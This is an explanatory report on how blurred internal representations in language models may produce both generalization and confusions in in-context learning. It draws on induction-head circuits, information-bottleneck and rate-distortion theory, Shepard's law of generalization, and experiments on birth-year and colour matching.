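# Lossy compression inside language models as a source of both generalization and error in in-context learning

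## What in-context learning is, and what lossy compression means here

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights (the numbers learned in training). A user who types four English words with their French translations, and then a fifth English word, will usually get its French translation. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, describes this as a new and poorly understood way of learning. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) distinguish two ways to measure it. One is the model's score on a particular task after a few examples. The other is the fall in its prediction error as a text goes on, which they measured by comparing the error at the 500th token (a word or piece of a word) with the error at the 50th.

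Suppose a prompt pairs words with arbitrary numbers (physician 7, carpenter 2, sailor 9) and ends with the word doctor. The sensible continuation is 7, and a model that treats doctor and physician as nearly the same item will produce it, even though the prompt doesn't pair doctor with anything. Now suppose a prompt describes two people: Marian Holt, who keeps bees, and Marion Holt, who keeps goats. Asked what Marion Holt keeps, a model that treats the two names as nearly the same item may well answer bees.

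The claim is that generalization and error in in-context learning both arise because a model's internal representations blur some distinctions between items. This blurring would let the model extend a pattern to similar items, but it would also make the model confuse items it should keep apart.

### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A language model splits text into tokens and gives each one an initial vector, a list of numbers that represents it. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a running sum at each position, called the residual stream. Every layer takes the vector as input, computes something and adds the result to it. By the later layers, the vector at the word "doctor" contains information about both the word itself and the words before it.

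The stream has a limited width, from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, and many components write to it. A single feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately, typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the dimensions a hundred to one. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the components must communicate in superposition, which means the stream carries more features than it has dimensions, so some features overlap.

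Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head works with small vectors, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, which it computes from the residual stream by fixed linear maps. At the present position it forms a query, q. At that position and every earlier one it forms a key, k, and a value, v. The dot product of the query with a key gives a score, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Apart from a scaling constant,

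weight on position j = exp(q · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(q · kₘ)

The head then adds up the values in proportion to these weights and writes the result into the stream at the present position.

This procedure doesn't require an exact match. Suppose the query for Marion scores 4 against the key that leads to goats and 2 against the key that leads to bees. The weights are then about 88 and 12 per cent, and the head passes on mostly information about goats. If the keys encode the two names almost identically, so that the scores are 4 and 3.8, the weights are about 55 and 45 per cent, and the head passes on a mixture of information about both animals.

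An attention head also uses only part of the information in the residual stream. Two vectors with thousands of dimensions can be clearly different and still produce the same key if they differ only in directions that the head's key map ignores.

### The induction circuit

The simplest well-understood mechanism of in-context learning is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads in different layers complete a repeated pattern. After A B … A, they raise the probability of B. For example, if each word is one token, the circuit should predict "Quill" after "Vera Quill waved and Vera".

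| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vera | nothing useful (no earlier token) |
| 2 | Quill | a trace of Vera |
| 3 | waved | a trace of Quill |
| 4 | and | a trace of waved |
| 5 | Vera | a trace of and |

The previous-token head is in an early layer. At every position, it attends to the position just before and copies information about the token there into the residual stream. Position 2 now holds its own token, Quill, and the information that Vera came before it.

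In a later layer, the induction head acts at position 5. It forms its query from the current token, Vera, and its keys from the traces in the right-hand column, so each key represents the token one place before it. The query therefore matches the key at position 2, which receives most of the attention weight. The value at position 2 carries the token Quill. The head copies this to position 5, making Quill a more likely next token. Without the one-place shift, the query would match the earlier Vera at position 1, and the head would copy Vera.

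The circuit needs at least two attention layers because the keys must already contain the output of another head, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two. When the present token has not occurred earlier, the head attends to the first token of the text and does nothing. In their hardest test, a string of random tokens repeated three times, the heads still attended to the right positions, even though the ordinary statistics of language were no help. Olsson and colleagues later used this behaviour to define an induction head as any head that raises the probability of B after A B … A in repeated random text.

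In this form the circuit copies exactly, but it finds matches with a dot product, which can be large for two vectors that are only similar. In the prompt with the numbers, the vector at 7 contains some information about physician. If the query for doctor overlaps with that information, the head copies 7. Olsson and colleagues proposed that large models do most of their in-context learning by this kind of approximate matching, and *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* identifies heads in four open models that copy word meanings, alongside heads that copy tokens verbatim. The same mechanism could swap bees and goats.

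Elhage and colleagues also found that one-layer models can use a single head for more than one phrase, which saves capacity but causes errors. For example, one head can raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". One part of the head sets how strongly "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and a separate part sets which words "keep" promotes, in this case "mind" and "bay". Because these parts are separate, the head can't link "in" only to "mind", so it also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This error comes from the trained weights, not from blurring between items in a prompt, so it illustrates the claim without being evidence for it.

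### Three meanings of compression

Writers on language models use "compression" to mean at least three things: a short code for a text, overlap between the representations of different items, and a summary of many examples in one vector. The claim concerns the last two.

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) showed that the next-token training loss, summed over a sequence, equals the length of a prequential code for that sequence. This code uses −log₂ p bits for each item, where p is the probability that a model fitted to all the earlier items gives to it. A model that learns quickly from its context therefore produces a short code, and training for short codes favours simple rules that fit the examples. The code is lossless, since a receiver with the same model can rebuild the whole sequence, so good compression in this sense does not require losing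 information.

Lossy compression discards something. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, define it as keeping only the information that matters for a goal, and compare it to an MP3 file, which drops frequencies that people can hardly hear, and to a JPEG image, which drops slight variations of colour. They use a standard formula for the trade-off, the information bottleneck. For an input X, a representation Z and a target Y to predict, the best encoding minimizes

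I(X; Z) − β · I(Y; Z)

I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The first term penalizes every detail of the input that the representation keeps, and the second rewards details that help prediction. When β is near zero, all inputs get the same representation, and when β is very large, the representation keeps everything about the input that helps predict the target.

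The formula shows why blurring could be both useful and harmful. "Doctor" and "physician" mostly occur in similar surroundings, so a model can give them overlapping vectors and still predict almost as well. "Marian" and "Marion" may also occur in similar surroundings on average, but in a particular prompt the correct answer can depend on which name appears. Conklin and colleagues apply the idea to what models retain during training. Applying it to items within a single prompt, as the claim does, requires separate evidence.

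A summary can instead lose the individual examples. If a prompt lists ten countries with their capitals, a model may form one internal vector that represents "give the capital". Researchers can insert such a task vector into a prompt without examples and get the same behaviour. Elmoznino and colleagues also place what a model has learned from its context in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the text. A task vector could keep the common rule and drop the ten individual pairs. The rule helps with an eleventh country, but not with a question about one of the ten that was a deliberate exception.

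### Lost information and unused information

Strictly speaking, a language model as a whole is not lossy. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token. The proof treats the distance between two prompts' vectors as a smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with measure zero. Some choice of weights always separates the two prompts, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random initialization therefore avoids the measure-zero set with probability one, and training by gradient descent does not lead into it.

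They also compared 100,000 prompts with one another, about five billion pairs, and found no two with the same vector in any model or layer they checked. Given GPT-2 Small's vectors at every position, their algorithm rebuilt 20-token prompts without error.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that a model's vectors for some pairs of distinct sequences come arbitrarily close as the sequences grow longer, assuming that information about position fades with distance. Their example compares a long run of identical tokens with a run one token longer. In the 16-bit formats that models commonly use, the two vectors can become identical, and then the model cannot respond differently to the two sequences. In a related test, they gave Gemini 1.5 a row of ones with a zero at the end and asked for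 the last digit. At about 300 digits, it began to answer one. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) gives an idea of how coarse the rounding must be to make vectors identical on more ordinary prompts. Rounding activations to 8 bits produced no such collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models, while rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number, mostly in deeper layers.

Outright loss does occur, but only in extreme conditions, which don't include two names that differ by a letter. The vectors for such names may still lie close together, or differ only in directions that few components read. Conklin and colleagues measure this kind of similarity. They assign each vector softly to a set of random reference directions, so vectors pointing almost the same way count as almost the same. A model can therefore look heavily compressed by this measure even though the theorem holds. *Recovering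 Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that exactly one prompt corresponds to each set of vectors, and that the difficulty lies in computing it efficiently. The algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues recovers the prompt by trying candidate tokens one after another. An attention head has only a few fixed linear maps and a softmax, so it cannot search this way and may be unable to use information that is still in the residual stream.

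Researchers usually tell these cases apart with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a given fact from a model's vectors. *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that a successful probe shows that the information is available, but not whether the model uses it. A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form that a simple classifier cannot read.

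Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, applied probes to a case much like that of the beekeeping and goat-keeping namesakes. The case tests binding, or keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity. A typical example is "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", from *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025). Karim and colleagues set KEY1 to apple and KEY2 to banana in their prompts, with hundreds of filler tokens after each, and then asked for KEY1. With 256 filler tokens, Qwen2.5-3B often gave a wrong value. On those failed trials, a probe on the final layer recovered the right value 74 per cent of the time, against about 2 per cent by chance. They measure the gap by dividing the information about the right value in the model's answer by the information about it in the internal vector. A ratio well below 1 means that the vector contained much more information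 about the right value than the answer did.

They attribute many of these errors to a bias towards the most recent value. The outputs of a model with this bias look just like those of a model that has blurred KEY1 and KEY2 together, so swapped attributes alone cannot support the claim.

A model can also use information for one question but not for another. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, studied lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." in Qwen3-32B, and found that a probe could read the previous character's trait from the tokens about the next one. They then transplanted activations between prompts to see which ones affected the model's answers. When the question was whether anyone in the list was tall, changing the activations on Alice's tokens changed the answer, but changing those on Bob's tokens had virtually no effect. Changing the activations on Bob's tokens did affect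 the answer when the question was who came after Alice.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives a philosophical reason to care about the difference. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but nobody would say that it represents the ink, because no one uses that information to navigate. Yetman reserves the word "representation" for states whose information the system can exploit and which help cause its behaviour, whereas machine-learning researchers use it for any internal vector.

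The distinction also matters in practice. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) points out that a model that lacks a fact needs someone to supply it, whereas a model that holds the fact without using it may be repairable while it runs. The evidence on the claim divides into the same two cases. If two items overlap so much that no later component can separate them, errors should follow the similarity of the items, whatever the question. If a probe can still separate them, errors should depend on which part of the model reads them, and similarity alone is likely to predict the errors less well.

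## 1987 to 2025: The theory that generalizing and telling apart trade off

The idea that errors follow similarity is older than language models. Psychologists have long recorded which colours, tones and tastes people mistake for one another. In 1987 Roger Shepard, a psychologist at Stanford University, proposed a law for such data: the chance that someone extends what they know about one item to another falls exponentially with the distance between the two. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, write the law as

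s(x, y) = exp(−d(x, y))

Researchers estimate the psychological distance d from people's responses, by placing items that draw similar responses close together on a map. An item one unit away gets 37 per cent of the full response, one two units away gets 14 per cent, and one three units away gets 5 per cent.

Later work turned this law into a theory of why a system that generalizes well should be worse at identification (telling which of several items was presented). The most exact version, from 2025, gives formulas for both abilities. The trade-off in these formulas depends on a particular way of comparing items, which language models may not use.

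### Explanations of Shepard's law

Suppose a bird eats a berry and falls ill. Other berries of the same kind are probably poisonous too, but the bird doesn't know how varied that kind is. Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, treat the kind as a region of psychological space with unknown size and position. The bird has to estimate the probability that a region containing the first berry also contains a second berry.

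The exponential curve is easiest to derive on a line. If an interval of length s contains the first berry, with every position equally likely, it also contains a berry at distance d with probability 1 − d/s, or zero if d is larger than s. The bird doesn't know s, so it has to average over all lengths, giving longer intervals more weight because they are more likely to contain the first berry. If the lengths follow an exponential distribution with rate μ, which assumes as little as possible about them beyond their average, the average probability is exactly exp(−μd). Shepard found that other reasonable assumptions about size give nearly the same curve.

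This explanation doesn't require any loss of information. The bird may see clearly that two berries differ and still avoid both, because they probably belong to the same kind.

Sims (2018), in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, derived the curve from information loss instead. Sims treats perception as a channel that turns each stimulus x into a perceived stimulus x̂. The channel can carry only a limited number of bits, so it makes mistakes, and each mistake has a cost L(x, x̂). Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, gives the channel with the lowest average cost for a given number of bits:

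p(x̂ | x) ∝ p(x̂) · exp(s · L(x, x̂))

Here s is negative, and the curve gets steeper as the channel's capacity grows. Shepard measured generalization between two stimuli by how often people give each one's response to the other, relative to how often they respond correctly. When Sims put the channel's probabilities into that measure, every term cancelled except the costs. If the cost is the same for mistakes in both directions and zero for correct responses, generalization equals exp(s · L). When the cost is distance, this is Shepard's law. The information bottleneck described earlier involves a similar tradeoff.

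Sims fitted the model to nine published experiments in which people identified stimuli such as tastes, colours, tones and lines of different lengths. The fit was very close, but Sims had estimated the penalty for each error from the same confusions the model was meant to explain. A stronger test used recordings of consonants in six levels of background noise. More noise reduces the information that reaches the listener, and the theory correctly predicted how much flatter the generalization curve would become, with no parameters left to adjust.

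Sims also analyzed JPEG compression as if it were a participant in an experiment, counting each pixel it replaced with a slightly different one as a confusion. The penalty for each confusion is known because the algorithm specifies it. Confusions again fell exponentially as the penalty rose, so the curve can arise in simple software as well as in a mind.

Frank (2018), in *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception*, derived the same curve from general properties of measurement scales and noted that the exceptions often follow a Gaussian curve. Because the exponential curve has at least three possible explanations, finding it in a language model's confusions would not by itself show that the model had lost information.

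Tests on people have supported the law well. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2024) found strong evidence for it in three sets of natural images, using 214,200 judgments of similarity and 390,819 of generalization. The original law covers only one known item and one new item, whereas a prompt often contains several examples. Tenenbaum and Griffiths extended it to several examples in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (2001).

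Their extension depends on the size principle, which favours the smallest set that fits the examples. Suppose a learner sees a dog and considers two sets, dogs with 10 members and animals with 100. If the example is a random draw from the true set, its probability is 1/10 for dogs and 1/100 for animals, so the example favours dogs by 10 to 1. Three dogs favour the smaller set by 1,000 to 1, so the learner generalizes more narrowly. Peterson and Griffiths tested this principle by checking whether features shared by few objects contribute more to people's similarity ratings than features shared by many. The rarer features contributed more in nearly all of 32 sets of words and in all five sets of images, though the strength of the effect varied widely.

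The width of generalization can therefore change, and a single counterexample can also narrow it. Shepard and Kannappan simulated a small network with 20 stimuli in a row. They rewarded responses to two of the stimuli, then withheld the reward for a near neighbour, and the response dropped sharply at the boundary. A model that adjusts to its prompt in this way could generalize broadly in one prompt and tell similar items apart in another.

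### The cost of handling several items

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller noticed that several human abilities have similar limits. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and they can tell apart roughly six tones when identifying them one at a time, which corresponds to about 2.5 bits of information. Miller suspected that the similarity was a coincidence. Frankland, Webb and Cohen (2021), in *No Coincidence, George*, argued that both limits result from a tradeoff between generalizing and telling items apart.

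They argue that people can represent an enormous number of new scenes by recombining codes they already have. Someone who sees a yellow square above a red one, for example, has probably never seen that exact display, but already has codes for yellow, red, square and above. Reusing codes also means that the items in a scene share parts, so they interfere with one another when a person has to hold several in mind at once.

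In a later draft, Frankland, Webb and colleagues gave similarity a larger role. If red and orange have similar codes, a person can generalize from poisonous red berries to orange ones, but is also more likely to confuse a red square with an orange one. Suppose 1,000 colours have 1,000-bit codes, spaced evenly along a line so that similar colours have similar codes. Neighbouring colours then differ in about one bit, so a single-bit error can turn one into the other. Random codes of the same length would differ from each other in about 500 bits, but they wouldn't show which colours are alike.

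They tested the idea in a simulated world with two features, such as colour and position, each with 256 values. Similarity fell exponentially with distance along each feature, and every comparison was noisy. The generalization test was to choose which of two items was closer to a third, and the identification test was to find a given item in a set. When similarity fell off very steeply, identification was perfect even for 256 items (8 bits). As similarity fell off more gradually, generalization improved up to a point, while identification dropped to at most about 3 bits, or eight distinguishable items, however large the set was.

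The limit in this simulation came from noise and the overlap between similar codes. It did not come from forgetting which colour went with which position, because each item had a single code that joined its two features. Frankland and colleagues suggest that the same tension limits neural networks that generalize as people do, but a simulation with chosen noise and a chosen similarity curve can't show how general the tension is.

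### The two tests and the choice rule

*Bound by semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical theory of the two tests. In both, the system sees several items and then a probe. In the generalization test, the probe is a new item, and the system has to choose the earlier item closest to it. In the identification test, the probe is one of the earlier items, and the system has to choose that one.

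The examples at the start of this report fit the two tests. "Doctor" is a new probe, and the right choice is the closest item, "physician". "Marion Holt" is a probe that already appears in the prompt.

A similarity function g gives a number for each pair of items, and the system chooses in proportion to it:

probability of choosing item i = g(xᵢ, p) / Σₖ g(xₖ, p)

where p is the probe. If g is the exponential of a dot product, this is the same formula that an attention head uses to set its weights. The theory, however, mostly uses a much simpler function. The similarity is 1 if two items lie within a distance ε of each other, and 0 otherwise. If every item has similarity 0, the system guesses.

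The paper calls ε the resolution, but a larger ε means less detail, the opposite of the everyday usage. As ε grows, more items count as similar, so the representations overlap more widely.

The scores depend on ε only through b, the share of the space that lies within ε of an item. If items are spread evenly around a circle and ε covers a tenth of the circumference in each direction, b is 0.2. In a uniform space, where b is the same everywhere, both formulas follow from a few cases.

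For generalization with two items:

- Exactly one item lies within ε of the probe, with probability 2b(1 − b). That item must be the closer one, so the system always chooses correctly.
- Both items lie within ε, with probability b². They look equally similar, so the system is right half the time.
- Neither item lies within ε, with probability (1 − b)². The system guesses and is again right half the time.

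Adding these up gives the probability of a correct generalization:

p_S = 2b(1 − b) + ½b² + ½(1 − b)² = ½ + b − b²

For identification, the correct item always has similarity 1, because it is the probe itself. The other item lies outside ε with probability 1 − b, and then the system is always right. With probability b it lies inside, and the system is right half the time. So

p_I = (1 − b) + ½b = 1 − b/2

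### What the formulas imply

With more than two items, the identification formula needs one more step. If k of the other items lie within ε of the probe, the system has k + 1 equally good candidates and picks the right one with probability 1/(k + 1). Averaging over k gives, for n items,

p_I = (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ) / (nb)

Nurisso and colleagues derive a longer formula for generalization with n items. The table shows both scores for two and for eight items.

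| b | Generalization, 2 items | Identification, 2 items | Generalization, 8 items | Identification, 8 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

With two items, raising the blur b from 0.1 to 0.5 improves generalization from 0.59 to 0.75 but lowers identification from 0.95 to 0.75. This trade-off ends at b = 0.5, where each item covers half of the space. Raising b further makes both worse, because both items then often count as similar to the probe and the system can't tell which is closer.

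With eight items, the best width is much smaller. Generalization peaks when b is about 0.17, and both scores are far lower at b = 0.5 than at b = 0.1. A system tuned to the best width for two items would therefore do badly with eight. For large n, the identification score is roughly 1/(nb), so it halves when n doubles. Nurisso and colleagues offer this as one reason people and large models struggle to keep track of many objects at once.

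Adding items can lower or raise generalization. At b = 0.1, generalization drops from 0.59 with two items to 0.48 with four, then rises to 0.52 with eight. Each extra item adds a wrong option, but also makes it more likely that at least one item is close enough to the probe to be recognized as similar.

Real collections of items are rarely uniform. For example, a vocabulary may have dozens of near-synonyms for "big" and hardly any for "photosynthesis". Nurisso and colleagues show that, in the two-item case, the variance of b across the space is subtracted from the generalization score. If b is 0.2 for half of the probes and 0.8 for the other half, its average is 0.5 and its variance is 0.09, so generalization falls from 0.75 to 0.66 while identification stays at 0.75.

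They also replace the zero similarity beyond ε with a small constant, Δ, which represents noise, so distant items affect the choice too. With Δ = 0.1, even a system with almost no overlap identifies one of two items correctly only 91 per cent of the time, and at b = 0.5 both scores fall from 0.75 to 0.70.

### Experiments on small and large networks

Nurisso and colleagues first looked for the trade-off in a tiny network from earlier work on superposition. The network squeezes 50 stimuli into 10 dimensions, compares them by dot product, and replaces negative results with zero (a ReLU). When they trained it only to reproduce its input, it learned to keep the stimuli apart, and identification improved but generalization did not.

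They then trained the network to judge which of two points on a circle was closer to a third. Identification and generalization scores both rose at first. Then generalization began to fall while identification kept rising, along a curve close to the theoretical one. The network had given distant points negative dot products, which the ReLU turned into zeros, so a cutoff like ε had formed without anyone building it in. The fall in generalization is odd because the training rewarded generalization, and the formulas don't explain why a network would move in that direction.

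The network's similarity function was not flat up to the cutoff. It declined roughly in a straight line, and for that shape Nurisso and colleagues derive different formulas:

p_S = ½ + b − 0.81b²
p_I = 1 − 0.31b

At b = 0.5 these give 0.80 for generalization and 0.85 for identification, compared with 0.75 for both under the flat function. Nurisso and colleagues call their trade-off curve universal because it holds for uniform spaces of any shape. But the curve depends on the similarity function, and one that declines gradually allows a system to do better at both tasks.

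The next experiment used ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, trained on photographs of 200 bird species with two goals: to identify the species and to place close evolutionary relatives near each other. Giving more weight to the evolutionary goal generally improved generalization and worsened identification. This is weaker evidence than the tiny network provides, because giving one goal more weight may well make a network worse at the other even if the theory is wrong. The results also depended on the distance below which two birds counted as similar. At one intermediate distance, both scores improved, and at very low and very high distances the weighting made little difference.

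To test language models, Nurisso and colleagues used birth years. Each prompt gave the birth years of two people and asked which of them was born closer to a third year. All the years fell between about 1200 and 2000. They tested three small models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models did well when the third year was near one of the birth years and worse as it moved away, even when simple subtraction gave a clear answer. Nurisso and colleagues estimate a cutoff of about 70 to 80 years.

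This test measures only generalization. Another also measures identification, using 2 to 100 people born between 800 and 1599. The models had to say either who was born closest to a given year, which tests generalization, or who was born in exactly that year, which tests identification. All three models did well at identification, and their identification scores fell only slowly as people were added. Their generalization scores never exceeded 0.7.

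Identification fell more slowly than the estimated cutoff predicts. A window of 75 years on either side covers about 19 per cent of the 800-year range. With b = 0.19, the formula gives an identification score of about 0.46 for ten people and 0.05 for 100. The models did much better than that, so they can't have found exact years using the same comparison that limited them when they looked for the nearest year. This is probably because the year in the question appears earlier in the prompt as the same digits, which lets a mechanism like the induction circuit find an exact match. Nurisso and colleagues draw a conclusion more favourable to the theory from differences between the models. Qwen generalized better than Gemma with few people, but its identification score fell faster, as the theory predicts for a model with a wider ε.

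The last experiments used two vision-language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which take images as well as text. When asked which of four black shapes was closest to a red cross, both models were reliable only when the cross was near one of the shapes. In a second task, they saw 4 to 12 coloured squares, each labelled with a letter, and had to match another square to one of them. Identification accuracy fell as squares were added, and the n-item formula fitted the decline once b was chosen to suit each model.

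The colour task also showed the shape of the similarity function. Nurisso and colleagues recorded the scores the models gave to the letters of wrong squares. These scores fell as the colours became less alike, then levelled off. The drop was close to a step in Gemma, much like the flat function in the theory, and more gradual in Qwen. This is the closest match between the theory and a large model. However, it concerns colours in images, and some of the confusion may arise when the model encodes the image, before it compares anything.

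### What the trade-off depends on

The theory assumes that the system encodes each item as a distinct representation and that any loss happens when it compares them. This suits language models, since Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely produce different internal vectors. The theorem therefore describes comparisons that ignore distinctions still present in the representations, not information that has disappeared from them.

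The trade-off applies to a single comparison, so it limits the whole model only if the model has to use that comparison both to generalize and to tell items apart. The theorem allows one attention head to match broadly and another to match exactly.

Even within one comparison, the trade-off requires some imprecision. Suppose similarity is highest when two items are identical and falls steadily with distance, with no cutoff and no noise. A system that always picks the best match would then identify every item perfectly and always choose the closest item for a new probe. Nurisso and colleagues similarly acknowledge that, under their own choice rule, if similarity falls exponentially, both scores approach 1 as the curve becomes steeper.

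A small amount of noise changes this. Take items on a circle with a circumference of 1, and let similarity be exp(−μd) plus a constant noise level of 0.001. With a gentle curve, μ = 10, the system picks an item at distance 0.3 over one at distance 0.45 about 81 per cent of the time. With a steep curve, μ = 50, both similarities are far smaller than the noise, so the system picks each item about half the time. Without the noise, it would have picked the nearer item more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The steep curve is still better at identification. For two items 0.1 apart, it scores 99 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the gentle curve.

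Whether language models have this trade-off therefore depends on what limits the precision of their comparisons. Nurisso and colleagues list several candidates, including noise in the computation, rounding, ReLUs that remove negative values, and poor coding of distant relationships. The ReLU explains the cutoff in their tiny network, but standard attention uses an exponential instead, which never reaches zero, so an attention head can still rank two distant items. Rounding or errors in the keys and queries could impose a limit, but the experiments don't show which of these produces the cutoff for birth years.

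The choice rule matters too, because it assumes that a system picks an item at random in proportion to its similarity. A match that is only slightly better therefore wins only slightly more often, whereas a language model set to give its most probable answer would choose the better match every time. Nurisso and colleagues note that the scores can also stand for average shares of similarity. In an attention head, an identification score of 0.75 would then mean that three quarters of the weight falls on the right item. Later layers might or might not turn that advantage into a correct answer every time.

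Finally, Nurisso and colleagues exclude compositional representations, which combine simpler parts. They say their theory can't yet cover syntax, analogy or arithmetic, although a model could answer the birth-year questions by subtraction. The exclusion also rules out much of what a prompt contains. In the theory, each item is a single point, and an error means choosing the wrong point. The description of Marian and Marion Holt contains two names, two animals and a link between each name and its animal. A model could keep the names and the animals distinct and still attach the goats to Marian, and the formulas can't represent that error.

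## 2021 to 2022: From exact copying to approximate matching

The induction circuit compares the present item with earlier ones, much like the system in the theory of Nurisso and colleagues. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described it mainly as a way of completing exact repeats. A year later, Olsson and colleagues proposed that large models contain similar circuits that complete A\* B\* … A with B, where A\* and B\* only resemble A and B. They called this a "fuzzy" or "nearest neighbor" version of the circuit and conjectured that such circuits account for most in-context learning in large models.

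### The evidence for approximate matching

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Early in training, every model with more than one layer abruptly developed attention heads that copy repeated random text, and in the same short window became much better at using context. The gap between their loss at the 50th token and their lower loss at the 500th grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

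The two changes could have a common cause, so the researchers also built models that mix each position's key with the key before it. An induction head in these models needs only one attention layer instead of two. One-layer models then made the same jump, and deeper models made it earlier. The researchers also used ablation on small models, switching off components to see which behaviour depends on them. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all the in-context learning depended on the induction heads.

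Olsson and colleagues identified the heads in these experiments by their exact copying. The experiments don't show whether the same heads also match similar items. The evidence that they do consists of a few examples from the 13-billion-parameter model and an argument about the mechanism.

One example is a head that helps with translation. When the prompt gives a sentence in English and then in French and German, the head attends from each word to the word in an earlier language whose translation should come next, even where the word order differs. It also matches exact repeats, and on repeated random tokens it puts about 85 per cent of its attention on the correct token.

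Another head matches pairs of words by category. Each line of the prompt has two words and a digit for their category: 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, and 3 for a colour and a fruit. At the colon before the digit, the head gives about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the right category, compared with about 25 per cent if attention were spread evenly over the four categories. After "January bird", it attends mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", even though the latter shares the word "bird". The task requires the head to ignore the difference between January and April but not the difference between January and grey. The head does this imperfectly, since about a third of its attention goes elsewhere.

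The proposed mechanism is that an induction head compares whatever earlier layers have written into the residual stream. If those layers represent an English word and its French translation in nearly the same way, a head that matches identical tokens will also match translations. Olsson and colleagues could not check this in detail because they had no method for tracing such circuits through feed-forward layers.

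"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its evidence for large models as mostly correlational. It reports no head ablations in the full-scale models and describes its examples as anecdotal. It also offers a rival explanation, that because large models have many more heads, other circuits built from several heads might form in the same training window and together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

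In a replication published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated how much of an induction head's effect exact matching explains. Scherlis replaced the head's attention pattern in a two-layer model with the plain rule for A B … A, which recovered about 65 per cent of the performance that the model loses without the head. Adding a rule for matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10 per cent. Scherlis also found that the copying part of the head promotes some words similar in meaning to the one it copies. Even very small models therefore show some approximation, though here it affects B more clearly than A.

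Exact matching also causes errors. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before the text mentions "Mrs Potter". Once the induction heads had formed, the models became worse at predicting "Potter" there, because they predicted "Dursley" again. This mistake came from matching too little of the context, not from blurred representations, since the three occurrences of "Mrs" are identical.

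### A worked example of attention

The softmax formula shows how one head can both generalize and confuse items. Suppose a head compares the current item with earlier ones in the prompt. In this invented example, an exact match scores 8, a near match scores 6, and each of twenty unrelated items scores 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 2,981 for the exact match, 403 for the near match and 20 for all the unrelated items together.

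The exact match therefore gets 88 per cent of the attention and the near match 12 per cent. If the prompt contains no exact match, the near match gets 95 per cent. The head can then retrieve information from the similar item, but that item also takes some of the attention from the exact match when both are present.

| Score of the near match | Its share with the exact match present | Its share with the exact match absent |
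|---|---|---|
| 7 | 27% | 98% |
| 6 | 12% | 95% |
| 5 | 5% | 88% |
| 4 | 2% | 73% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 50% |

Lowering the near match to 3 almost removes the intrusion. But the head then generalizes poorly, because half of its attention goes to unrelated items when the exact match is missing.

When there is only one near match, a score of 5 is a compromise that works fairly well in both cases. It works less well as near matches accumulate. Ten near matches that score 6 together receive 57 per cent of the attention, while the exact match receives 42 per cent. If the same wrong answer follows all ten, the head passes on more information about the wrong answer than about the right one.

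The compromise also depends on the size of the scores. Doubling them all, to 16, 12 and 0, cuts the intrusion to 2 per cent and raises the near match's share when alone to more than 99.9 per cent. Both abilities improve, as they do in the formulas of Nurisso and colleagues when similarity falls exponentially and the curve gets steeper. But larger scores don't help if the head ranks the items wrongly. If an error in the keys makes the near match score 8.5 against 8 for the exact match, the near match gets about 62 per cent of the attention, and doubling the scores raises this to 73 per cent.

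### Blending in associative memories

The same arithmetic appears in the theory of associative memory. A Hopfield network, a type of model that dates from 1982, stores a set of patterns and retrieves the one most like a given cue. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, designed a version for continuous vectors and found that its retrieval step is the attention formula. For stored patterns xᵢ and a cue ξ, one step gives

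new state = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(β xᵢ · ξ) / Σₖ exp(β xₖ · ξ)

The patterns act as keys, the cue is the query, and β sets how heavily the network weights the best match. An attention head does the same, except that it adds up values instead of the patterns.

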